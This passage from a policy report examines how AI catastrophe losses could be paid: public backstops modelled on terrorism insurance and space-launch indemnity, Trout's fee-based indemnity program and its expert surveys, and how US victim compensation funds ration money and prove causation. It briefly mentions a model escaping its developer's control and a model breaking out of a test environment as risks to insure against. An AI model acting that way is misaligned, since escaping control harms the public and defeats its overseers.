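The $25.5 billion tower would leave victims with $14.5 billion of the $40 billion loss unpaid in event B, and more than 97 percent of the $1 trillion loss unpaid in event C. Layered schemes often put public money at the top because a government can tax and borrow on a scale that no group of companies can match.

### Who receives the public money

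A government can reinsure insurers, reimbursing them for part of what they pay out. That helps only people whose losses an insurance policy covers. The government can instead indemnify the company by paying its legal debts, but victims must first show that the company is liable. The US Department of Energy gives this kind of indemnity to the contractors that run its nuclear sites.

A government can also pay victims directly, whether or not anyone is liable or insured. Congress did this for people injured in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for the families of the dead.

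The weakest commitment is a promise that the legislature will act after a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act makes this promise to victims of an accident that costs more than the nuclear industry's insurance and pool can pay. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the damage, at least one compensation plan and proposals for raising the money, which can include a tax on the industry. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public." But a future Congress would still have to vote for the money, and victims probably couldn't force it to.

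### Reinsurance for terrorist attacks

The September 11 attacks of 2001 cost insurers about $60 billion in today's money, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and has the federal government reimburse part of their losses.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) describes how the program would work after a terrorist attack. Insurers first pay claims under their ordinary policies. The Treasury secretary must then certify the attack, which has to cause more than $5 million in insured losses. Losses from certified attacks must also exceed $200 million in the year, an amount called the program trigger.

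Each insurer pays a deductible, which the U.S. Treasury Department's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) defines as 20 percent of the insurer's previous-year premiums on the covered kinds of insurance. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible. Once total insured losses pass $100 billion, neither the government nor the insurers owe any more (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so policyholders bear the rest.

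The government charges nothing in advance for this cover, but afterwards it must recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies. The calculation starts with an industry retention, which is the lesser of total insured losses and about $53.3 billion (the 2025 figure). The government subtracts the losses that insurers bore themselves and must collect 140 percent of the difference.

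The table shows how this would work for three attacks, assuming that the affected insurers share each loss in proportion to their premiums.

| Insured loss | Yearly premiums of the affected insurers | Insurers bear | Treasury pays | Treasury must recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | $314 billion (the whole market) | $40 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $40 billion | $100 billion | $24 billion | $16 billion | $22.4 billion |
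| $100 billion | $200 billion | $52 billion | $48 billion | $1.8 billion |

In the first attack, the loss is spread so widely that no insurer's losses exceed its deductible. In the second, policyholders across the country pay back more than the government spent, so the government acts more like an expensive lender than an insurer. Taxpayers carry a large risk only in the third. The Treasury could choose to recover more of that money, but the surcharge for doing so can't exceed 3 percent.

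The Treasury has never certified an attack, so nobody knows how quickly the program would pay. The program has a better record of keeping insurance available. Terrorism cover became widely available after 2002, and estimates of the share of the market that buys it range from about 60 to nearly 80 percent. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the market stayed stable even as Congress shifted more of the risk to insurers, especially after 2015. This suggests that a government can start with generous cover and gradually reduce it.

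Congress has found it harder to end the program entirely. It intended the program to last three years but has extended it four times, once after letting it lapse for 12 days. The program now expires at the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, reported that the Senate voted on 28 September to extend it to 2034. The House had passed a different bill in June, and no agreed version appears to have become law by early December.

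GAO also found that some insurers disagreed with the Treasury about which losses count toward the $200 million trigger and the $100 billion cap. Those insurers counted the part of a loss that policyholders bear. An AI backstop would need a clear rule on whether to count it, since billions of dollars could depend on the answer.

TRIA itself would cover few AI disasters. The statute requires that a person commit the attack to coerce the American public or government, so harm caused by a model that escaped its developer's control would not qualify. An attack by a terrorist who used a model to make a pathogen might qualify, but many private policies exclude biological attacks, and the government reimburses insurers only for what those policies cover. The program also excludes life and health insurance.

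### Space launch

American space law puts the government's layer of compensation in the middle. Under a scheme Congress created in 1988, a launch company must insure itself against claims by the public. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the amount for each launch by estimating the largest loss that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening. The company never has to buy more than $500 million of cover.

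The government covers the next layer, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion now. Above that, the launch company is liable again, with no cap. Suppose a rocket causes $8 billion of damage and the company carries $500 million of insurance. The insurer would pay the first $500 million, the government about $4 billion and the company the last $3.5 billion. Under Price-Anderson, a nuclear operator would not owe that last $3.5 billion.

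The launch company therefore still has a reason to prevent the largest accidents, provided it has assets left to lose. It has much less reason to worry about losses within the government's layer, for which it pays no fee. It loses the government's protection if it caused the accident through wilful misconduct.

This guarantee is also weaker than it first appears, because Congress must provide the money, either in advance or by approving a compensation plan after the accident. A 2015 law extended the guarantee, but only for license applications received by the end of September 2025, so companies that applied later depend on a further extension.

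### A $200 billion public layer

Suppose a government promised to pay up to $200 billion above the $25.5 billion tower.

| | Loss | Developers pay | Government pays | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | $2 billion | $2 billion | Nothing | 100 percent |
| Event B | $40 billion | $25.5 billion | $14.5 billion | 100 percent |
| Event C | $1 trillion | $25.5 billion | $200 billion | 22.6 percent |

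Event B has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so it adds $14.5 million a year to the government's expected cost. Event C, at 1 in 10,000, adds $20 million. The total of $34.5 million a year is the break-even fee, the charge that would cover the government's losses on average over a very long time.

At that rate, the government would need 420 years to collect the $14.5 billion for a single event B, so the fee can't build a fund that is ready when a disaster happens. The government would have to borrow, and the main reason for using public cover is that it can borrow cheaply. Private cover of the same size would cost $2 billion a year at the 1 percent charge assumed earlier.

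But the break-even fee doesn't compensate taxpayers for bearing this risk. A trillion-dollar disaster would probably also reduce tax revenue, so the government would owe the money when it had less coming in.

In event C, most of the government's money goes to people whom the developer could not have paid, but in event B it replaces money that the developer has. The developer owns $60 billion, but the tower caps its contribution at $5.5 billion, and taxpayers then contribute $14.5 billion. Without a fee, this would subsidize a solvent company.

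Shared residual liability would avoid this. The developer would use all its own assets before its competitors or the government paid anything, so event B would cost taxpayers nothing. The break-even fee would fall to $20 million a year. Victims of event C would receive $280 billion, or 28 percent of their losses instead of 22.6 percent.

A legislature could also copy the launch scheme and make the developer liable again above the government's layer. Victims of event C would again receive 28 percent, because the developer would pay its remaining $54.5 billion. But taxpayers would still cover part of the damage from event B, even though the developer could have paid for it.

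The fee's effect on safety depends on whether the fee changes with the risk. By halving the probability of event B, the $10 million testing program would save the government $7.25 million a year and the developer $2.75 million in liability. Under a flat fee, the developer would save only the $2.75 million. If the fee fell with the risk, the developer would save the full $10 million and break even on the program. It would clearly gain only if the industry pool also reduced its charge.

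### Trout's indemnity program

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes a government program that every developer training a model above a set threshold would have to join. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and in return the government would indemnify them against disasters too large to insure. Trout prefers indemnity to reinsurance because it bypasses insurers and lets the government influence developers directly.

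The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of training operations multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the training methods. If new methods let developers get the same result with half the operations, the factor would double and the fee would stay the same. This corrects a weakness of caps based on raw compute, although a government agency would have to estimate the factor.

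The agency would also estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. The probabilities would come from a regular survey, perhaps yearly, of independent experts and developers. Respondents might estimate how likely a particular disaster is within a certain time for a model trained with a given amount of effective compute. A developer that had not answered the latest survey could not train a new frontier model until the next survey.

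The respondents might lie, or answer without much thought. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec, a researcher at MIT, published in 2004. Respondents give their own answers and predict how everyone else will answer. Part of each person's score depends on how accurate their predictions were. The other part rewards an answer for being more common than the group predicted:

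Information score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

Suppose the survey asks whether event C's yearly probability is above 1 in 10,000. Respondents predict on average that 20 percent will say yes, but 30 percent do. A "yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, while a "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to say so than the rest of the group expects, so the honest answer looks to them like the one that will be surprisingly common. Prelec showed that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is each respondent's best strategy if the others are honest and the group is large enough.

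Developers have a reason to understate the risk. If their answers could reduce a $34.5 million fee by a tenth, a false answer could save each of them almost $3.5 million a year. Trout suggests either making the survey payments large enough to outweigh this, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would also be experts with no stake in the result. The government would impose heavy fines for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

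These defenses are reasonable but may not be enough for an industry with so few companies. Five developers that answer the same survey every year can learn to rely on one another to answer falsely, without making an agreement that a whistleblower could reveal. If the government ignores each company's answers about itself, a developer can no longer lower its own fee directly, but it may gain by exaggerating its rivals' risks. Trout relies on that rivalry to break up collusion, but even if it does, the government could still be left with bad estimates.

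Having a majority of independent experts would reduce the damage, but outsiders often don't know what a developer has found in its own tests. Trout says the survey would let companies reveal what their private information implies about risk without disclosing the information itself. This is an advantage over inspections. But relying more on outsiders to keep developers honest means the survey uses less of what only the developers know.

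The survey also needs respondents to predict one another's answers from their own knowledge. For this reason, Trout would forbid participants from running their own expert surveys shortly before the official one. But other people already publish surveys of AI researchers, and the government could hardly ban those.

The most serious problem is that the scoring never compares an answer with what happens. People can soon check how often it rains when a weather forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, but nobody can build such a record for a 1 in 10,000 disaster. If most experts shared a mistaken view of event C, the survey would pay them to report it honestly. If the true probability were 1 in 1,000 and they all said 1 in 10,000, the break-even fee would be set at $34.5 million a year instead of $214.5 million.

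Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. In a 2013 test by Ray Weaver and Prelec, the method discouraged people from claiming to recognize things that did not exist. That is useful evidence about honesty, but it can't show whether experts can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened. A government could partly address this by also asking experts about smaller events, such as whether a model will break out of a test environment within a year, and then giving more weight to those whose answers were accurate.

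Because the probabilities can't be verified, the resulting fee should be treated as a rough charge. Juries, regulators and insurers would have the same difficulty, so they have no advantage over a survey in this respect.

### What the fee would reward

Trout criticizes the fee nuclear operators once paid for federal indemnity because it depended only on a reactor's size, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. The rate was $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. The operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor therefore paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of cover.

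A fee based on effective compute could repeat this mistake. If experts were surveyed only about models of a certain size, a developer with excellent safeguards would pay the same as a careless one. Trout mentions individualized fees and expects developers to learn from the survey questions which risks to reduce. For that to work, the questions would have to cover particular developers or safeguards, and experts would need to know even more about each company.

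The program would also charge for risks that no government could compensate, such as human extinction. Even a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $80 billion, so a fee that reflected it would stop the training run. Trout accepts that the program would work partly as a tax on dangerous activity. For extinction, it could only be a tax, since nobody would be left to compensate.

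Trout would use some of the revenue for safety research, because a developer that pays for such research shares the benefits with its competitors and so has too little reason to fund it. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing:

Total funding = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

Under the formula, the government would add nothing if one developer gave $5 million to a project, but it would add $20 million if five developers each gave $1 million, for a total of $25 million. The formula therefore favors research that several companies want.

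The formula also rewards cheating. A developer that disguised its $5 million as five separate contributions would gain $20 million of public money for its favorite project. Trout notes that the formula needs protection against this kind of fraud and against companies that agree to fund one another's projects. With only a handful of developers, auditors could probably catch false identities more easily than secret agreements.

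Fees spent on research would not be available for victims, but the fees could never accumulate fast enough to pay for a catastrophe. Either way, the government would have to back the indemnity with its ability to borrow.

Trout would give the program an expiry date or gradually make private companies take on more of the risk. TRIA's history suggests that gradually shifting the risk is more reliable. Its expiry dates have given Congress regular chances to reduce the government's share, but Congress has never let the program lapse for more than 12 days.

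### Estimates of the nuclear subsidy

Economists have tried for decades to calculate what the Price-Anderson liability limit is worth to nuclear operators. In an estimate published in 1990, Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell used the premiums that insurers charged for different amounts of cover to infer how likely the insurers thought large accidents were, then extended the pattern to losses above the limit. They estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year per reactor before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress increased the operators' contributions in 1988.

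In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and put the subsidy at about $2.3 million. A 2008 Congressional Budget Office comparison of power plant costs put it at about $600,000 per reactor, less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor | Total for 95 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, after the 1988 changes | $22 million | $2.1 billion |
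| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $2.3 million | $219 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $600,000 | $57 million |

The highest figure is more than 36 times the lowest, even without adjusting for inflation. Premiums for a few hundred million dollars of cover contain little information about an accident that costs tens of billions, so small changes in method have a large effect on the estimates. All three estimates predate the Fukushima accident.

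An estimate for AI would probably be even less certain than the nuclear one, because insurers have never sold enough AI catastrophe cover to show how large they think the risk is. If the range were as wide as the nuclear one and centered on $34.5 million, the break-even fee could be anywhere from about $6 million to $207 million a year.

These studies measure what operators save compared with unlimited liability, but an operator without a cap could still go bankrupt. Victims would therefore bear some of the risk above the cap even without the law. Similarly, if the developer pays no fee for the AI public layer, it gains only $14.5 million of the layer's expected cost of $34.5 million a year, because that is all it could have paid on its own. The rest helps victims who would otherwise have gone unpaid.

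### Whether the state would pay anyway

The usual objection to a public backstop is moral hazard. A company that expects someone else to pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent it. Trout replies that a government can't credibly promise to refuse help after a catastrophe, or to let a critical industry collapse. If taxpayers will bear the risk anyway, the government would do better to charge companies for it in advance and use the fee to encourage care.

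Recent history partly supports this. Japan financed the compensation for Fukushima even though its Supreme Court found the state not liable. Congress created the fund for victims of the 2001 attacks within 11 days, in the same law that gave the airlines financial help and limited their liability. But the families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing received no comparable fund. Government help seems likely after a very large disaster, but how much the government pays, and to whom, depends on politics.

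Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar prediction in a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had raised the nuclear precedent. Altman said that the federal government becomes the "insurer of last resort" when something gets large enough, and that he expected this to happen with AI. He did not expect the government to write insurance policies as it had for nuclear power.

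In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's spending on chips and data centers. After criticism, she said that OpenAI was not seeking one and that the word had "muddied the point." Altman wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad business decisions. Friar had been talking about investment losses, not disaster claims, but a government that guaranteed a developer's loans would have a financial reason to keep that developer in business after a catastrophe.

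Trout's argument combines two kinds of rescue that affect developers differently. If the government compensates victims and then collects what it can from the developer, the developer still loses as much as it would under uncapped liability, so its incentive to take care doesn't change. But if the government pays the developer's debts and lets its owners keep the company, that incentive weakens. Trout calls this "charity hazard," a term economists first used for homeowners who skip flood insurance because they expect disaster relief.

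Suppose the developer thinks there is an even chance that the government would take over its entire $40 billion liability for event B. Its expected payment for that event would fall from $40 million to $20 million a year, and halving the event's probability would save it $10 million a year instead of $20 million. If the government instead paid victims and took over their claims against the developer, the saving would remain $20 million.

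The likelihood of public relief for victims is therefore a reason to plan that relief in advance, while keeping the developer liable for as much as it can pay. It doesn't justify free indemnity for developers. Relief can still encourage carelessness among potential victims, such as a hospital that decides not to back up its records. A scheme could address that by having businesses bear a small part of their own losses, as terrorism insurance already does through deductibles.

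The case for public reinsurance is stronger when private insurance might disappear. Trout and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare this to the aftermath of the 2001 attacks, when the loss of terrorism insurance stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) shows that a government can keep an insurance market open for more than two decades without paying a claim.

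That purpose requires a promise to insurers, which can be much smaller than a promise to pay every victim of event C. The purpose does not justify capping what a solvent developer owes. If a legislature does cap the developer's liability, it should charge the developer at least the expected cost of the public money that replaces the developer's own, which is $14.5 million a year in the worked example.

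## How claimants are paid when the money may run out

A $200 billion government layer would raise the money available after event C, the $1 trillion loss, to $225.5 billion. An injured person could still get nothing if she missed a deadline or couldn't prove what made her ill. Three US compensation programs show how much such rules matter. One has found in favor of about half the claimants whose cases it decided, and another has paid fewer than one in a hundred.

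### Three American programs

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program covers 16 routine vaccines. A claimant files a petition against the federal health secretary, and a court officer called a special master decides it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes two ways to prove cause. The easier way is to show that the injury matches an official table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination they must appear. The law then presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. A claimant whose injury doesn't match must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

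Claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The program pays for medical care, lost earnings and pain, though inflation has eroded the value of its $250,000 limits. It also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the petition fails, as long as the claimant filed in good faith and had a reasonable basis for the claim.

The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) covers products used in public health emergencies, including Covid-19 vaccines. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, decides the claims, and no court can review its decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries*, claimants generally have to file within a year of receiving the product. VICP claimants have three years from their first symptom. Unless the injury is on a CICP table, the claimant needs compelling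 medical and scientific evidence that the product directly caused it. The program pays medical expenses, lost employment income and a death benefit, but nothing for pain or legal fees.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) first paid people hurt in the 2001 attacks and the families of those killed, and closed to new claims in 2003. Congress reopened it in 2011 for people who became ill after exposure to the dust and debris. Szymendera (2024), in *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*, explains that these claimants must have been at one of the sites and have a listed physical illness, and that their exposure there must be "substantially likely" to have been a significant factor in the illness. Guidelines set the minimum hours of exposure needed to meet this test. A search and rescue worker at the World Trade Center in the first four days needed at least 4 hours there,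 while someone who only passed through Lower Manhattan, outside the dust cloud, needed 20.

The table uses official figures from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) and *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), and from the VCF's monthly statistics (2026).

| | VICP, since 1988 | CICP, Covid-19 claims | VCF, since 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,152 | 112,302 |
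| Eligibility decisions | 26,670 | 7,407 | About 97,000 |
| Share found eligible | 50 percent | 1.5 percent | 81 percent |
| Waiting time | 2 to 3 years on average | 6,745 claims still pending | About 16 months for complete claims |
| Right to sue | Claimant sees the award, then accepts it or sues | Almost none, whatever the decision | Claimant gives it up to receive an award |

The average VICP award is about $378,000, and the reopened VCF has awarded about $240,000 per claim. CICP awards vary widely. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026), a blog post relaying HRSA's figures, reports four new payments in June 2026 that totaled $392,679, including a death benefit of $370,376. The other three averaged about $7,400.

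### Which rules made the difference

The CICP denied 7,298 Covid-19 claims, most of them because the claimant did not provide the requested medical records (2,944) or missed the filing deadline (2,633). Another 1,457 had insufficient evidence.

But relaxing those two rules would not have brought the program's approval rate close to the VICP's. Officials decided 1,566 Covid-19 claims on the medical evidence and approved 109 of them, or 7 percent. If the late and incomplete claims had succeeded at the same rate, the program would have approved about 500 of its 7,407 claims. Of the decided VICP petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 74 percent ended in compensation.

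The standard of proof probably explains much of this gap. A VICP claimant has a lawyer, an independent decision-maker and often a presumption of cause. About 60 percent of VICP compensation comes from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A CICP claimant needs compelling evidence about a new product, and may have to file before researchers have produced any. For at least the first part of the pandemic, no CICP injury table covered Covid-19 products.

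The rules can't explain everything, because the claims also differ. Most recent VICP petitions concern flu vaccines, whose side effects doctors know well, and many Covid-19 claimants may have been wrong about the cause of their illness. The VICP has also rejected large groups of weak claims. It dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal years 2011 and 2012, a third of all its dismissals, mostly after special masters rejected test cases that blamed vaccines for autism.

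Careful individual decisions are slow and expensive. The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) can have only eight special masters, and in September 2025 they had more than 3,400 petitions pending, or over 400 each. Lawyers' fees and costs took 31 percent of its compensation payments that fiscal year. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) relies on standard criteria and limits lawyers' fees to 10 percent of an award. Its administrative costs are less than 3 percent of its spending, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

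Standard criteria still require evidence, which gets harder to find with time. Many VCF claimants can no longer document where they were in September 2001. Employers and other organizations, including a volunteer fire department, now give the fund lists of people who were at the sites directly. An AI fund could get hospital records and network logs the same way, but only if somebody preserves them, so a statute should require that from the first day.

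An AI fund would also need staff it could call on at short notice. GAO found that the CICP received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 related to Covid-19. By June 2024 it had decided only a quarter of its claims. After Three Mile Island, insurers had adjusters and money in place within days. An AI fund might sit idle for 20 years, so it could keep contracts with insurers who would provide adjusters when a disaster happens.

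### Dividing $25 billion among $40 billion of claims

Good procedures can't prevent a shortage. A fund with $25 billion, roughly the size of the industry tower, would be $15 billion short if it faced $10 billion of claims for death and injury and $30 billion for property damage and financial loss.

The simplest rule is first come, first served, which pays every valid claim in full until the money is gone. It is quick, but it favors claimants who already have lawyers. If companies with property claims filed first, they would collect $25 billion, or 83 percent of their losses, and the injured would get nothing. If the injured filed first, they would recover all of their losses and property owners would recover half of theirs.

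The VCF in effect used this rule until 2019. Congress had limited its funding to $7.375 billion. According to VCF figures, the fund had awarded nearly $5 billion on more than 21,000 claims by February 2019, leaving about $2.375 billion for almost 20,000 pending claims and amendments and almost two more years of new ones. The special master, Rupa Bhattacharyya, cut awards by 50 percent for people who had filed by 1 February and by 70 percent for those who filed later. Claimants who already had award letters kept the full amount. She acknowledged that the cuts were "horribly unfair," according to WABC's *9/11 Victim Compensation Fund to cut payments to sick first responders, families* (2019).

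The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) made its shortage worse by warning of it. In October 2018 the fund asked for public comment on what to do if money ran short, and indicated that any cuts would spare claims already filed. More than 8,100 people filed over the next four months, almost as many as in a normal year, and the fund had to abandon that promise, according to its *Determination of Funding Insufficiency* (2019). A legislature can avoid this kind of rush if the statute sets out how a shortage will be shared, regardless of when claims are filed.

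Under equal proportions, everyone in the example receives 62.5 percent of their claim, so the injured collect $6.25 billion and property owners $18.75 billion. Congress originally chose this method for a separate fund for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, according to Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*. An administrator can't calculate the final percentage until all the claims are in, so it has to pay a cautious first installment and top it up later, as the international oil fund did after the *Prestige* spill.

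When a claimant has already received money from another source, the size of a cut also depends on whether the fund applies it before or after subtracting that money. In one of the VCF's examples, a person has a $90,000 loss and a $35,000 lawsuit settlement, so the ordinary award is $55,000. In 2019 the fund halved the loss to $45,000 and then subtracted the settlement, which left $10,000, a cut of 82 percent. Subtracting the settlement first and then halving the result would have left $27,500. The VCF interpreted its statute as requiring it to halve the loss first. An AI law should require subtracting the settlement first, so that a 50 percent cut reduces the award by 50 percent.

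A third rule pays claims for death and injury first. Those claimants receive their full $10 billion, and the remaining $15 billion covers 50 percent of the property claims. Compared with paying every claim the same percentage, this moves $3.75 billion from property owners to death and injury claimants.

This priority is easier to defend when the property owners are large companies than when a family whose uninsured house burned down recovers half its loss while someone with a broken wrist recovers everything. One remedy is to pay property insurers last. If insurers had already paid $12 billion of the property losses and were claiming that money back, the other owners would share the $15 billion among $18 billion of claims and recover 83 percent, while the insurers would recover nothing. Insurers might respond by charging more to cover AI losses or by excluding them, which is a real drawback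 when so many are already writing exclusions. Even so, insurers, unlike the family, have collected premiums for taking this risk.

A scheme may also need to set priorities among injured people's claims. When the VCF cut awards in 2019, it did not reduce the fixed payments for a death and for the victim's spouse and dependents, or the payments for burial and medical expenses. With only $8 billion in the fund, an AI scheme could similarly pay medical bills and a basic death benefit first and reduce the awards for lost earnings and pain.

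### Injuries that appear late

All of these rules leave nothing for people whose injuries appear after the money has gone. The fund could prepare for later claims by holding back money at the start. If another $5 billion of injury claims arrived over ten years, it would need to have held back $5 billion to pay them in full under injury priority, or about $2.8 billion to pay them the same share as all other claims under equal proportions.

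| Rule | First injury claims ($10 billion) | Property claims ($30 billion) | Late injury claims ($5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, property owners file first | 0 percent | 83 percent | 0 percent |
| Equal proportions, no reserve | 62.5 percent | 62.5 percent | 0 percent |
| Equal proportions, with reserve | 55.6 percent | 55.6 percent | 55.6 percent |
| Injury priority, no reserve | 100 percent | 50 percent | 0 percent |
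| Injury priority, with reserve | 100 percent | 33 percent | 100 percent |

If the late claims never came, a fund that gave priority to injuries could release the reserve to property owners and restore their payments to 50 percent. They would have waited ten years for part of their money, but that seems fair when the alternative was to risk leaving late victims with nothing.

Choosing the size of the reserve is much harder, as the September 11 funds show. The original VCF awarded $7.05 billion to 5,560 claimants. Insurance Journal reported in June 2004 that it had rejected more than a third of injury claims. It generally covered only people present within 12 hours of the crashes, or 96 hours for rescue workers. The reopened fund has since awarded $18.56 billion. To pay both groups from a fixed sum, the first special master would have had to hold back 72 percent of it for illnesses not yet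 diagnosed, which the families of the dead would hardly have accepted in 2002.

Medical knowledge changed too. The list of covered illnesses included no cancers until September 2012, when the health program that maintains it added more than 60 types. Some of these cancers take years to develop. The program assumes, for example, that mesothelioma takes at least 11 years to appear after exposure.

A fixed reserve could therefore work for a cyberattack, since most victims would discover their losses within months. It would work poorly for an engineered pathogen or a chemical release, where the government would have to promise to pay later claims as they came in. Congress eventually did this for the VCF, which can now accept claims until October 2090. In September 2019, Bhattacharyya reported in *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* that the fund was restoring $193.7 million to nearly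 1,700 people whose awards she had cut. But they recovered the money because Congress acted, and the victims of an AI disaster might have less political support than the World Trade Center firefighters.

### Proving that an AI model was involved

If someone used two AI models and several textbooks to make a virus that killed 3,000 people, each family might be able to prove what killed their relative, but hardly any could prove which model supplied the crucial advice. Tran argues that the opacity of AI systems and the number of companies behind them already put claimants at a disadvantage in court. The CICP's standard would make this worse, because compelling evidence that one model directly caused the deaths might not exist.

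Claimants to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) had to prove that the attacks had harmed them, but not which airline or airport had let the hijackers through. Under a similar AI law, a panel of experts could decide once, for all claimants, whether an AI model had been a significant factor in the disaster. Claimants would then have to prove only that the disaster had harmed them, and courts could decide later which developer should repay the fund.

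If the panel concluded that a model had contributed to the harm but couldn't identify which one, victims would get nothing from a fund that depended on the responsible developer's money. An industry pool could still pay them. Some developers would be paying for another company's mistake, but that happens in a pool even when the responsible developer is known.

A table of presumed injuries would work well for the virus. It might cover anyone in an affected region who developed listed symptoms within 30 days. Some would have had an ordinary infection. If the fund wrongly paid 20,000 of them $50,000 each, the mistakes would cost $1 billion, or 4 percent of a $25 billion fund. That might be cheaper than investigating every claim, but in a shortage the money would come from people whom the virus had harmed. Requiring a laboratory test where one was available would reduce these mistakes without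 excluding people who fell ill before tests existed.

Cyberattacks don't fit such a table as easily. If an attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, some of the patients who die that week would have died anyway. Presuming that the attack caused every death would be too generous, and demanding proof in each case would exclude nearly everyone. The fund could presume causation for specific failures, such as a stopped ventilator or a canceled emergency operation, and review the other claims individually.

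### Small losses, foreign victims and the edge of the threshold

A cyberattack could also cost 20 million people $200 each, or $4 billion. No existing program could process that many claims one at a time. The VICP decided about 1,300 petitions in fiscal year 2025, and at that rate 20 million would take more than 15,000 years. The VCF is far more efficient, but 3 percent of its average award is $7,200, 36 times the size of each of these claims.

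Banks or phone companies could credit customers automatically if their records showed who had lost what. Without such records, the fund should probably reject claims below a minimum, such as $500, and keep the money for people with serious injuries. The developer should still have to pay for the small losses it caused, perhaps directly into the fund. Otherwise it would pay nothing for a disaster that caused $4 billion of harm entirely through losses below the minimum, and it would have less reason to prevent such disasters.

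An AI model can harm people in countries whose governments have no say over its developer. Tran points out that these victims face uncertainty over which country's courts and laws apply, and that compensation varies widely between countries. The VCF has received claims from abroad, but claimants had to have been at one of the three American sites. An AI fund would need a rule for people who had never been in the United States.

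If half of the $10 billion in injury claims came from abroad, excluding those claims would free $5 billion. With injuries still paid first, American property owners would then recover 67 percent of their losses instead of 50 percent. It would be hard to justify leaving injured people unpaid so that companies could recover more for their buildings.

Whether the fund should pay foreign victims depends largely on who finances it. American taxpayers could reasonably decline to compensate victims worldwide for harm caused by a private company's product, and Tran doubts more generally that the public should bear private technological risks without a clear public benefit. Those objections don't apply to money from developers. A law that capped what developers owed to foreign victims and also excluded those victims from the fund would limit their claims without giving them anything in return. The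 Paris Convention on nuclear liability forbids discrimination by nationality or residence, and an AI law could apply the same rule to developers' contributions. If the law did exclude foreign victims, it should let them sue developers for the full amount of their losses.

The statutory threshold creates a similar gap for domestic victims. If a $25 billion fund opened to all victims' families only once 100 people had died, the families of 99 victims would have to sue instead. With claims of $5 million each, they would seek $495 million in total. The developer in the worked example could pay that, but a start-up with $50 million could pay only about 10 cents per dollar claimed.

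The death toll may also take years to reach the threshold of 100. A family could settle for little in the first year and then learn that the hundredth victim had died in the third. Counting expected deaths as well as confirmed ones would help, and so would letting the fund pay smaller groups of victims when the developer can't. In this example, paying these smaller groups would cost $445 million, less than 2 percent of the fund, and would give lawyers much less reason to fight over the hundredth death.

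### What claimants should give up

Compensation funds usually require claimants to give something up in return for faster and more certain payment. Suppose a woman with a $5 million claim has an even chance of winning in court, a lawyer who takes a third, and a five-year wait. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and with no interest on the award, her lawsuit is worth about $1.3 million today. Even if she were certain to win, it would be worth only about $2.6 million. A fund that immediately paid 62.5 percent of her loss would give her about $3.1 million. But if the fund paid a flat $250,000, as the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program does for a death, she would do much better by suing.

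A claimant can choose sensibly between a fund's payment and a lawsuit only if she knows what the fund will pay. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) rightly lets claimants see the judgment before they accept or reject it. They can also withdraw and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days. But their right to sue is limited, because the law generally bars suits over a vaccine's unavoidable side effects. Claimants in the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) have even less choice. Federal law shields the makers of Covid-19 vaccines from nearly all suits except those over wilful misconduct, so someone the program turns down usually has no other way to seek compensation.

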